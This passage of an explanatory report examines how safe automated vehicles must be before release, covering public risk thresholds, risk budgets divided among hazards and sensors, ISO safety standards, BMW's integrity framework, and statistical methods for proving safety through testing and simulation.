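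These limits rest on old studies of other technologies, and Junietz and colleagues warn that the public may not accept them. But unlike a single average, the limits show that the same death rate can be acceptable to passengers and unacceptable to pedestrians.

### Deploying early or waiting

A lenient initial limit is easier to defend if early deployment saves lives in the long run. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, made the best-known case for this in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared modelled US road deaths if automated vehicles went on sale when they were 10% safer than the average driver with deaths if release waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

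As a rough estimate, if automated vehicles replaced human drivers on a tenth of US miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent 390 of the approximately 3,900 deaths expected on those miles each year. Waiting ten years to deploy them would therefore lead to 3,900 additional deaths even if the vehicles never improved, and more if they improved by learning from experience on the road.

Aviation offers some support. Junietz and colleagues cite Airbus data showing that each new generation of airliners began with a higher fatal accident rate than the aircraft already in service, but had the lowest rate within five to ten years. New aircraft made few flights at first, however, so their early rates are uncertain. Pilots also still supervise the automation, and aviation has strict accident reporting. A robotaxi company without similar reporting might learn much less from its early crashes.

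A 10% improvement is also very hard to verify. Over 220 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo had driven by March 2026, average human driving would produce 2.6 deaths, and a fleet 10% safer would produce 2.4. So a policy of deploying vehicles as soon as they are slightly safer would in practice depend on somebody's belief that they are safer.

Philip Koopman's main objection would apply even if the numbers were certain. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives a deliberately extreme example in which automation cuts US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman thinks the public would still reject the technology, with good reason. He calls such patterns risk hot spots. More realistic ones include repeated failures at emergency scenes, in floodwater or near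 stopped school buses. Burton's example is a system that is more likely to hit motorway construction workers, who are so rare along the road that they barely affect its average rate of harm.

Koopman also argues, with the law professor William Widen, that a good average safety record should not excuse negligence. Courts judge a driver on the facts of the case, and someone who has saved a thousand lives can still be punished for killing one person. They say the same standard should apply to a computer that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, even if its fleet has halved the death rate.

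Average safety figures can also include improvements that don't come from automation. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet with 10% fewer deaths than ordinary cars, where the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking. People driving those same cars would be safer still. Some real data supports this concern. Goodall (2023) estimated that early adopters of one automation feature had 11% more crashes with it on than off. Counting only crashes that are the automated vehicle's fault creates a similar problem. Robotaxis that brake unexpectedly might get hit from behind twice as often as human drivers without being legally to blame. Koopman and Widen therefore want automated vehicles to have lower rates of both at-fault crashes and all crashes than human drivers.

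Cheap automated travel could raise total deaths while making each mile safer. If deaths per mile fell by 10% but people travelled 15% further, total deaths would rise by 3.5%.

Koopman proposes keeping positive risk balance as one of several conditions, all of which a vehicle must meet. The others include driving competently and defensively, obeying road rules unless there is a good reason not to, and not substantially increasing the risk to any identifiable group. A vehicle that made its passengers safer would therefore still fail if it substantially increased the risk to pedestrians.

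Adding such conditions has drawbacks that Koopman says little about. Regulators who checked 20 groups of road users, each with a 5% chance of appearing worse off through random variation, would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Each condition may also delay a vehicle that would have saved lives. If the only alternative to Koopman's 10,000 deaths really were 40,000, refusing the technology would be hard to defend.

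But a company that knows its cars run red lights near schools can usually fix the software or keep the cars away from schools. The useful comparison is therefore between deploying now and deploying after the fix, and a delay of a few months causes far fewer deaths than the decades-long delays in RAND's scenarios. Kalra and Groves have the stronger case against waiting for near-perfect cars, but Koopman is more convincing that a known, fixable pattern of harm shouldn't be tolerated. ALARP leads to much the same conclusion, since it requires a fix whenever the cost is proportionate, however safe the cars already are on average.

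### How much safer the public wants these vehicles to be

Surveys suggest that a 10% improvement would satisfy few people. Liu, Yang and Xu (2018), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people. Some judged whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable for self-driving vehicles, and others judged the same levels for human-driven ones. To reach the same rate of acceptance, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe. Koopman and Widen note that this meets only the study's threshold for tolerable risk, and that its threshold for broad acceptance is a hundredfold improvement. Half the respondents wanted risk to be that low. A hundredfold improvement would reduce US road deaths from 39,254 a year to about 390.

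Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found similarly high demands in three studies with 4,566 participants in total. Two of the reasons were that people distrust algorithms and that most consider themselves better than average drivers, so a car that is safer than the average driver may still seem less safe to them than driving themselves.

People's survey answers may not predict what they do once a cheap, convenient robotaxi is available. Junietz and colleagues expect media coverage to affect acceptance too, and note that a fatal crash in the first days of service could turn opinion against a system even if the crash was bad luck.

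The survey figures also need a baseline before anyone can use them as a target. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A system that drove only on the safest type could therefore appear about five times as safe as human drivers on the most dangerous type, even if it were no safer than the people who already drive on the same roads as it does.

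## Dividing the target among hazards and components

A limit such as one death per ten million hours applies to the whole vehicle, so engineers cannot test a camera or a braking controller against it directly. They first have to divide it among the ways the vehicle could kill someone, and then work out how often each component may fail. Dividing the limit also makes evidence easier to collect, because a sensor that is allowed to fail once in 300 attempts needs far fewer tests than a vehicle that is allowed to fail once in millions of hours.

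### A budget for each severity of harm

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, treat the limit as a budget. Their norm sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, from a frightened pedestrian or a dented bumper up to a death. Engineers then sort all possible incidents into types, such as a collision with a pedestrian at under 10 km/h, and estimate what share of each type ends in each class. The budget holds if, for every class,

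sum over all incident types of (frequency of the type × share ending in this class) < permitted frequency of the class

In one invented example, 70% of collisions with pedestrians or cyclists at under 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. If the norm allowed one moderate injury per million hours, these collisions could happen at most once per 300,000 hours. The real limit would be stricter, because faster collisions also cause moderate injuries and use up part of the same allowance. Each incident type's limit then becomes a safety goal, a top-level requirement for the vehicle.

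*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) gives a norm for pedestrian impacts that draws on Swedish injury data. The norm allows one impact per 100,000 hours at speeds below 10 km/h and becomes ten times stricter with each further 10 km/h, reaching one per billion hours above 40 km/h.

The main advantage of this approach is completeness. A conventional hazard analysis starts from a list of dangerous situations, and that list has no obvious end for a car driving itself through a city. But every collision involves another object and an impact speed, so a classification based on those can include crashes whose causes nobody foresaw. Crashes that the vehicle provokes between other road users are harder to classify. Faults and insufficiencies count against the same budget because the norm limits outcomes whatever their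 cause.

Dividing the budget also decides who bears the risk, so it can violate Koopman and Widen's condition against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. Warg and colleagues give the example of engineers who find that children are harder for the vehicle to avoid than adults, and so assign all the permitted deaths to collisions with children. A separate limit for children would help only if the perception software can distinguish children from adults. A separate limit for pedestrians with haemophilia would not help, because no camera can detect the condition.

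### From a death rate to a miss rate

In the terms of *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, an error such as failing to slow down leads to a hazardous event only if someone such as a pedestrian is nearby. The link between a component's errors and the harm they do is therefore a product:

rate of harm = rate of exposure × probability of error per exposure × probability of harm given the error

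Suppose the vehicle's budget is one death per ten million hours, and a tenth of it goes to pedestrians the vehicle fails to see. That allows one such death per 100 million hours. If the vehicle has one relevant encounter with a pedestrian every 100 hours, and one miss in ten is fatal, then

permitted miss rate = (1/100,000,000) ÷ (1/100 × 1/10) = 1 in 100,000 encounters

An engineer can test a perception system against that number, but it depends heavily on the assumed exposure to pedestrians. Krook and colleagues assume one pedestrian per 100 hours on urban roads at 30 km/h. For highways at the same speed, they assume one per 100,000 hours, which would loosen the permitted miss rate to 1 in 100. A sensor that meets the target for a motorway traffic jam could therefore fall far short of the one for a town.

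Exposure also depends on how the vehicle drives. Warg and colleagues consider a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s². In an ordinary car, the danger depends on how often drivers need to brake harder than that. An automated car that avoids braking harder than 3 m/s² for comfort will plan ahead and rarely need more than 4 m/s². If it detects the fault, it can also slow down. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) turns this idea into constraints on driving decisions.

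The formula suits brief events. For continuous tasks, such as following a lorry, Werling and colleagues multiply the share of driving time spent on the task by the hourly error rate during that task. If a car spends a tenth of its time behind lorries and brakes too weakly once per 10,000 hours of following them, the error occurs once per 100,000 hours of driving.

Engineers must divide the whole vehicle's permitted error rate among perception, planning and control. Krook and colleagues do this by proving mathematically that the car hits no pedestrian as long as each component stays within stated tolerances, such as a maximum error in the pedestrian's position. Engineers then only need to show how rarely the components exceed those tolerances. On urban roads at 50 km/h, the assumed exposure is one pedestrian per 1,000 hours. The norm allows an impact below 10 km/h in 1% of these encounters,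 so the three components' probabilities of exceeding their tolerances may add up to 1%.

The limit for impacts above 40 km/h on the same roads is one in a million encounters, though. A proof that rules out all impacts does not show how fast the car will be going if a tolerance fails, so without separate evidence on impact speed, the components would have to meet the one-in-a-million limit. The proof also assumes a maximum walking speed for pedestrians, and Krook and colleagues do not validate that assumption.

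### When two sensors miss the same pedestrian

Suppose the target is to miss at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000. No available sensor is that reliable, but two different sensors each miss 1 in 300. If their misses are independent and the car brakes whenever either one detects somebody, both fail in 1 encounter out of 90,000, which nearly meets the target.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a cause that defeats both at once:

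probability that both miss = (1/10 × 1/300) + (9/10 × 1/300)² = 0.000342

The joint rate is about 1 in 2,900 encounters, or 34 times the permitted rate. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Even if both sensors failed a tenth as often, the joint rate would still be over three times the permitted rate unless the shared fraction also fell. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and the calculation is a simple version of the beta-factor model, in which beta is the shared fraction.

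Shared causes are easy to overlook in testing. In 1,000 test encounters, each of these sensors would miss about three pedestrians, which is enough for a rough estimate of its miss rate. But there would be a 71% chance of seeing no joint misses, and the engineers might conclude that the sensors were independent. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the dependence from such rare failures is difficult. They recommend combining sensors that work on different physical principles and training their software on separate data, but this doesn't remove every shared cause. Radar and lidar, for example, can both have difficulty separating a stationary object from its background.

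Sensors can also fail together because their error rates rise in the same conditions. Suppose two sensors miss pedestrians only in the darkest tenth of encounters, where each misses 1 in 30. Each still misses 1 in 300 overall. Even if their misses in the dark are independent, both fail in 1 in 900 dark encounters, or 1 in 9,000 overall. That is ten times the rate of 1 in 90,000 found by multiplying their average miss rates.

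The same problem affects the other factors in the chain. Rain shortens the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and lengthens the distance it needs to stop, so multiplying two annual averages understates the risk. Similarly, if a car loses control of its steering on ice and its backup is to brake to a halt, the ice weakens the braking too.

### What the standards cover

ISO 26262, the standard for faults, divides risk by category. Engineers rate each hazardous event by the severity of the possible injuries, the exposure to the situation, and its controllability, meaning how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. A table converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, or into no level if ordinary quality management is enough.

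The level determines how rigorous the development must be. For software, this means methods such as automated code analysis and tests that run every line and branch. The standard sets no failure rate for software, and Werling and colleagues note that there is no broadly accepted way to validate one statistically. It does set targets for random hardware failures, which may violate a safety goal less than once per 100 million hours at level D and less than once per ten million hours at level C. Levels A and B have no binding figure.

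These targets apply to each safety goal separately, so they set no limit for the vehicle as a whole. If a car had 100 level D goals and only just met the target for each, its hardware could violate one of them every million hours. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that ISO 26262 never states the acceptable risk behind its levels or how much each level must reduce the risk. A similar problem can arise within a single goal. Warg and colleagues observe that thousands of software elements can inherit the goal's level without the standard becoming stricter to account for their number.

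For insufficiencies, ISO 21448 has engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that turn a weakness into hazardous behaviour. They also set an acceptance criterion and a validation target, which is the amount of evidence needed to show that the vehicle meets the criterion. An annex to the standard demonstrates the step between the two:

permitted rate of hazardous behaviour = permitted rate of harm ÷ (probability of a dangerous scenario × probability that nobody avoids the harm × probability that it is severe)

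If the permitted rate is one death per 100 million hours and each of the three probabilities is one in ten, the hazardous behaviour may occur once per 100,000 hours. The annex then converts this rate into an amount of testing.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, find serious faults in this example. They use the case of a lorry with sheets of ice on its roof. An automated car might follow too closely because it fails to detect the ice, or it might detect the ice falling and swerve badly. Either behaviour can lead to ice hitting the car and injuring its passengers, so the two risks have to be added. The annex covers only one behaviour at a time.

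The annex also takes its probabilities from existing field data, which may not fit a car that uses motorways more often and so spends more time behind lorries. It also makes each probability depend only on the step before, although the chance of severe harm may depend on everything that led up to the crash. Putze and colleagues propose adding up the risk from every combination of triggering condition, behaviour and hazardous event. The total is a safe upper bound because it counts overlapping cases more than once, but calculating it requires many more estimates, most of which depend on the particular vehicle.

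Putze and colleagues also point out that the main text of ISO 21448 does not require quantifying risk, so a manufacturer can follow the standard with a purely qualitative assessment.

ISO/TS 5083:2025 brings ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 into a single process for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, supplementing both standards without replacing either. It is a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects still under development. BSI publishes the British edition as *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025).

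### How BMW combined the uncertainties

BMW needed a way to connect the vehicle's overall limit to its components before that specification appeared. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 21448 calls for breaking down this limit at Level 3 but is vague about how, and ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance on AI in vehicles, treats the breakdown as already done. Their Safety Integrity Framework gives each hazard scenario a provisional share of the total risk. The simplified numbers they use to explain the method don't measure how safe BMW's car is.

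Some scenarios are so rare that they need no countermeasure. Even if the car never reacted to a tree falling into the gap between it and the vehicle ahead, such accidents would cause only 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours. In another example, making automatic lane changes safe would require an unrealistically low failure rate from the planned sensors, so the engineers drop the feature.

Their main example is a stopped vehicle that juts into the lane. The vehicle ahead steers around it, and the automated car suddenly has to brake. This happens once every 50 hours. If the car doesn't react, it always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. A budget of one death per billion hours for this scenario means the car may fail to react at most once in 2 million encounters.

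Proving that directly would take about 2 million encounters without a failure. The car therefore uses separate camera, lidar and radar channels and brakes when at least two detect the obstacle, so an error in one channel can neither prevent braking nor trigger it unnecessarily. In 1,000 staged encounters, the three channels miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. If their misses are independent, two or more channels fail together about once in 91,000 encounters. Testing the complete system as a black box would take roughly 100 times as many encounters to support the same estimate. This estimated failure rate is still 22 times what the budget allows, and it depends on the misses being independent.

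The full analysis replaces that assumption with a more detailed model, which includes the distance at which each channel detects the obstacle, since even a late detection can reduce the speed of the crash. Engineers measure how that distance changes with the car's speed and the obstacle's position and angle. They represent these relationships in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities linking them. A computer draws 100,000 random encounters from the network and calculates the collision speed and chance of injury in each. Because all three channels and the brakes face the same conditions in each simulated encounter, the model accounts for much of their tendency to fail together.

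The choice of test conditions affects what the model can include. In a demonstration with artificial data, 100 tests that changed one condition at a time showed no effect from the obstacle's angle, because the car's speed was kept low while the angle varied, and at low speed the angle made no difference. Another 96 tests, covering all 16 combinations of high and low values, did show the effect.

The simulation of the stopped vehicle gives 1,120 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, over seven times the example's rate for human drivers in all situations combined. Most of the risk comes from high speed, which delays detection and lengthens braking, and more accurate brake control would barely reduce the risk. In the fleet data, these obstacles appear when the next lane is congested, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may travel than the traffic beside it.

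The detailed calculation is more useful here than an integrity level. ISO 26262 assigns this scenario level B, but engineers could not have learned from the level alone that the car was approaching too fast. The simulated rate is still only as accurate as the model. Its confidence interval of about 20% either way covers only the randomness of the simulation, and would be the same if the engineers had left out an important condition.

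### Hazards missing from the list

A hazard that nobody lists gets no share of the budget and no tests. Suppose a car never recognises one kind of temporary barrier, which it encounters once every 10,000 hours, and one in 100 of those encounters is fatal. That barrier alone would cause one death per million hours, ten times the budget of one per ten million. A test fleet that drove 2,000 hours in total would have an 82% chance of never encountering it.

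Those deaths would count under the quantitative risk norm, since its incident types cover every collision. But to prevent crashes, engineers still have to search for the situations that lead to them. Werling and colleagues know of no search method that is sure to find them all. They reduce the chance of omissions by leaving causes out of the first search, so that "the car fails to brake for a pedestrian" is one entry whether the reason is rain, a software bug or a broken camera.

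They also monitor the cars after release, because the search will have missed some hazards and others will become more common as traffic changes. In one of their examples, a team reviews every emergency stop the cars make on their own and switches the system off on any stretch of road where incidents cluster. Monitoring helps most with hazards that produce warning signs before anyone is hurt. A car that doesn't recognise the barrier at all won't make an emergency stop for it, so the first sign of trouble might be a crash.

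## Showing before release that the target is met

Once engineers know how often a vehicle and its parts may fail, they have to show that the vehicle stays within those limits before the public relies on it. The most direct way is to drive test vehicles for enough miles to show this. Showing that a vehicle meets a limit on deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles, even if no one dies during the test, so researchers have looked for methods that need less driving.

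### Driving without a failure

Suppose a car causes deaths at an average rate of *r* per mile, and each death is independent of the others. Its chance of covering *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). To rule out this rate with confidence *C*, a tester keeps driving until a car with that rate would have only a 1 − *C* chance of a clean record:

miles = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence, the distance is

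3.00 / (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) = 250 million miles

The same formula works for hours. A target of one death per ten million hours requires 30 million hours without a death, which would take 100 cars 34 years of nonstop driving.

The 95% confidence level means that a car with a death rate above the target would have less than a 5% chance of completing the test distance without a death. The probability that a car that passes is safe also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test.

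A lower confidence level requires less driving. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires no particular level, and its worked example uses 67%. That level would reduce the distance to 92 million miles, while 99% would require 384 million. The formula also assumes that the car and its software stay the same throughout the test, and that the test roads match the ones the public will use.

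### When failures occur

A death during the test doesn't make the evidence useless, but it lengthens the distance. The tester now needs to drive far enough that a car with the benchmark rate would have only a 5% chance of causing so few deaths. If λ is the number of deaths that such a car would average over the test, and *k* is the number that occurred, the exact Poisson bound comes from solving

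sum from *i* = 0 to *k* of (e^(−λ) × λ^*i* / *i*!) = 1 − *C*

and dividing λ by the benchmark rate. With no deaths, this reduces to the earlier formula.

| Deaths in the test | λ at 95% confidence | Miles needed | Observed deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 250 million | 0 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 395 million | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 525 million | 0.38 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 876 million | 0.57 |
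| 10 | 16.96 | 1.41 billion | 0.71 |

Testers have to choose the permitted number of deaths in advance. If a company plans for 250 million miles without a death, has one, and then extends the test to 395 million miles with one death permitted, it gives the car a second opportunity to pass by luck. For a car whose death rate exactly equals the benchmark, the overall chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it again.

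Sequential tests let testers check the results continually under stopping rules fixed beforehand. Testers then don't have to restart after every failure, but a test with no failures is rarely any shorter. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, a standard sequential test could require less driving than the fixed distance only if testers accepted a roughly 92% chance of failing a vehicle that is good enough.

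### RAND's three distances

The best-known figures come from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for RAND. They used the US death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and calculated the distance needed for three different claims, each at 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no failures in the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
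| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, 400 years to drive 8.8 billion and 500 years to drive 11 billion.

The 275-million-mile test is comparatively short because it allows no deaths. A car that was 20% safer than human drivers would average 2.4 deaths over that distance and have only a 9% chance of passing. Such a car needs a test that allows some deaths, and the tester then has to distinguish its record from that of human drivers. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause 10.9 deaths on average and the car 8.7. Chance typically moves the car's total by about three either way, which hides the difference. Over 11 billion miles, the difference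 grows to about 25 deaths, while the random variation grows only to about ten.

Kalra and Paddock express this as

miles = car's rate × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (human rate − car's rate))²

The 1.645 sets a 5% risk of passing a car that is no better than human drivers, and the 0.842 sets a 20% risk of failing one that is 20% better. Because the difference between the rates is squared, small improvements take far more miles to prove, and an improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

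Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes an exchange among safety engineers in which Derek Jones calls the 400-year estimate silly and points out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, replies that the study is about what anyone can know before allowing that many cars onto the road. He compares this with aviation, where the records show that most large airliners turned out to be safe, but the regulator has to judge at certification whether a new type will be an exception.

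Strigini has the stronger argument about release, because Jones's fleet would produce the evidence by exposing the public to the risk being measured. The table does show that a developer could feasibly check injury and crash rates with a few million miles of driving if the car performs very well, although a low crash rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate.

### Counting earlier evidence

The mileage formula leaves out everything known about a car before its first test drive, but Bayesian inference can include it. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. This gives a probability that the true rate is below the target.

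The number of miles required also depends on the choice of prior. If the assessor treats all rates as equally likely beforehand (a flat prior), showing with 95% probability that the rate is below 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles takes 250 million miles without a death, as before. With Jeffreys' prior, another common choice for people who claim no prior knowledge, it takes 160 million, even though neither prior contains any evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until engineers agree on how to build a better one from expert knowledge and older test data.

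In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its engineering goal, rather than a complete prior. The method then searches all the priors consistent with that belief for the one that gives the least favourable result.

In their example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, but the claim to prove is only that the car is at least as safe as they are. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal, and the least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% of the probability on a car that is slightly worse than human drivers. The odds that the car is at least as safe as human drivers therefore start at 9 to 1. They have to reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, which takes 69 million miles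 without a death. Kalra and Paddock's method requires 275 million miles for the same claim. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence in the goal, the 69 million miles rises to 476 million.

The result therefore depends mostly on the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple, separately verified safety system that can stop the car, together with the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. That is plausible for a brake controller but harder to justify for a neural network that has to recognise every pedestrian, and there is no long record of comparable driverless cars to draw on.

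The advantage also disappears after a death. Supporting a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles with the same 90% confidence requires about 190 million miles without a death. After one death, it requires 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a flat prior. This is because, after a death, the least favourable prior is one in which a car that meets the goal would be almost perfect, so a single death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

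Poor records can undermine even this cautious approach. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either lets the car proceed or intervenes, so it can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. The paper finds that when a log counts failures without recording their type, an assessor who tries to be conservative can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The type can be hard to identify because, once the monitor has braked, nobody can observe whether a crash would have followed.

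### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they provide evidence sooner. Extreme-value analysis uses them to estimate how often crashes would occur. Engineers choose a measure of danger, such as the time left before a collision, and record its worst values. They then fit a curve to those values and extend it to zero, where a crash occurs.

In a hypothetical fleet, the time to collision falls below 1 second once per 100 hours, below 0.8 seconds once per 1,000 hours, and below 0.6 seconds once per 10,000 hours. Each reduction of 0.2 seconds makes the event ten times rarer. If the pattern continues to zero, the fleet will have one collision per 10 million hours, and engineers can estimate this from perhaps 100,000 hours of driving.

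The estimate depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If each tenfold reduction really took 0.25 seconds, the collision rate would be ten times higher. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to recordings of ordinary driving and obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, using far less distance than a conventional test. But the results varied considerably with the measure of danger and how the researchers fitted the curve.

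The main assumption of extreme-value analysis is that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. That is reasonable for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, but a car that fails to detect cyclists at all may have no close calls before it hits one. The method is therefore better at estimating the risk from known weaknesses than at finding new ones.

Counts of human takeovers are even less suitable as a substitute for crash counts. Zhao and colleagues argue that extrapolating the trend in takeovers can help a company plan its testing but should not be the direct basis for a safety decision. Takeovers might decline because the software has improved, the test drivers have become less cautious, or the company has chosen easier roads.

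### Sampling scenarios

Most of a test drive is uneventful. Scenario-based testing skips to situations that could cause a crash, such as a car cutting in or a child running out from behind a van. To turn the results into a crash rate, engineers weight each scenario by how often the car will meet it:

crash rate = sum over scenarios of (encounters per hour × probability of a crash per encounter)

If cut-ins occur once an hour and one in 10 million ends in a crash, they contribute one crash per 10 million hours. If pedestrians step out suddenly once per 100 hours and the car hits one in 100,000, they contribute the same. Encounter rates come from recorded traffic, and crash probabilities from test tracks or simulation.

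The mileage formula applies to scenarios too. Showing with 95% confidence that the car hits a pedestrian in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters takes 300,000 encounters without a collision. That is too many to stage on a track, but a computer can simulate them.

The result is only as complete as the list of scenarios, and it also depends on the car behaving predictably between the tested cases. If the car stops safely at 40 and 50 km/h, engineers would like to assume that it also stops safely at 45. Betschinske and colleagues cite evidence that this assumption does not hold in general. They also found no agreed threshold for how much of the ODD a set of scenarios must cover.

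Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then correcting for the imbalance:

weight of a simulated case = its probability in real traffic / its probability in the test

For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out with less than a second's warning in 1 encounter out of 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in a tenth of those cases. The probability of a collision is 1 in 100,000, so engineers would have to simulate 10 million ordinary encounters to see about 100 collisions. If they make half the simulated pedestrians step out this late, they will see about 100 collisions in 2,000 encounters. They then weight each collision by 1/5,000, because such short warnings are 5,000 times more common in these simulations than in ordinary encounters. This gives the same estimate of 1 in 100,000 with 5,000 times fewer simulations.

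In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) sped up safety testing by training simulated vehicles to make hostile manoeuvres at critical moments. They weighted the results to match normal traffic, and also drove a real automated car on test tracks among the simulated vehicles. Their method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

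Such savings depend on oversampling the right conditions. In the pedestrian example, suppose the car also hits 1 in 100,000 of the pedestrians who give it plenty of warning. That doubles the true risk, but the test includes only 1,000 such pedestrians, so it has a 99% chance of missing the problem. If it does, the engineers would unknowingly report half the true risk.

Companies could in principle apply the same weighting to real driving by choosing difficult routes. Betschinske and colleagues found no published study that had done so. Describing a road, its traffic and its weather takes so many variables that calculating reliable weights would be difficult, and collecting the data for them could require as much driving as the method was meant to save.

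### Combining component tests

Engineers can also test the parts separately and calculate how often they will fail together. Werling and colleagues used this approach at BMW to avoid what they call the "approval trap", in which a company builds a car and then finds that proving it safe would take many years of driving.

For the pair of sensors described earlier, each allowed to miss 1 pedestrian in 300, about 1,100 encounters with no misses by either would show with 95% confidence that both sensors meet their limits. Showing directly that the pair meets its combined limit of 1 in 90,000 would take about 270,000 encounters. The first approach needs fewer encounters almost entirely because it assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. The 1,100 encounters are too few to confirm that assumption, so it has to be supported by knowledge of how the sensors work.

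A similar calculation can use the frequent events that lead up to a failure. Automatic emergency braking may often predict a collision that isn't going to happen, but only rarely brake because of it:

rate of false braking = rate of false predictions × share that trigger the brakes

Engineers can measure false predictions from a fairly short drive and may be able to estimate the share from older recordings. If they estimate each factor with 97.5% confidence, they can have at least 95% confidence in the product of the two. The older recordings are the weak point, since an earlier car may have made different mistakes.

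Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including most of those described above, and found that all had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace road driving. They describe their ratings as subjective, and the car-parts company Continental funded the work. Their preference for methods that examine the events before a failure is still sensible, because engineers can use those methods to learn what to fix as well as to estimate the failure rate.

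### Checking the simulator

Simulation can supply millions of dangerous encounters, but the results are useful only if the simulated car crashes when the real one would. Engineers usually start by validating the parts of the simulator. They compare the simulated car's stopping distance with track measurements, its camera and radar detections with those of real sensors in the same positions, and the behaviour of simulated road users with recorded traffic. Then they repeat a set of complete track tests in the simulator and compare the outcomes. They need to include tests they didn't use to tune the simulator, because otherwise good agreement may only show that the tuning worked.

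The United Nations guidelines *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving* (2022) also call for checks that the simulator suits the particular claim and that its users have the right training. A simulator that accurately reproduces braking on dry roads might be useless for snow.

Comparing passes and failures in the simulator with those on the track is not enough to validate the simulator for very rare events. If the two agree in 300 out of 300 paired tests, the engineers can be 95% confident that they disagree in fewer than 1% of similar cases. But a simulator that misses a crash in 1 encounter out of 1,000 would still have a 74% chance of matching the track in all 300 tests. If the engineers then used it to claim that the car crashes in 1 encounter out of 100,000, the simulator's error could be 100 times as large as the risk they reported.

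Measured quantities, such as stopping distance, are more informative. Suppose the simulated car stops half a metre shorter than the real one. The simulation will then miss every crash in which the real car needed up to half a metre more to stop. If these crashes occur in 1 encounter in 10,000, they add a risk ten times the claimed 1 in 100,000. Engineers who know about the error can correct the simulator or include the uncertainty in their estimate.

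Betschinske and colleagues conclude that current models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles are not accurate enough for simulation to replace road testing entirely, and warn that small errors can grow as they pass through the software. The problem is most serious for perception. A simulated pedestrian that looks slightly artificial may be easier or harder for a neural network to recognise than a real one, and engineers can't tell which from the picture quality.

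### When the software changes

All these methods produce evidence about a particular version of the car, but developers change their software constantly. Les Chambers, a systems engineer, argues that any edit to the code, or even to one neural-network parameter, invalidates a safety claim based on earlier hours of driving. He cites the Cloudflare outage of July 2019, when one faulty firewall rule took down a large part of the internet.

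The objection seriously weakens evidence from mileage. The 100-car fleet in the RAND study drives about 22 million miles a year. If its software changes every month, each version gets 1.8 million miles. Even if no one dies, that distance is only enough to rule out rates above 164 deaths per 100 million miles, 137 times the rate for human drivers.

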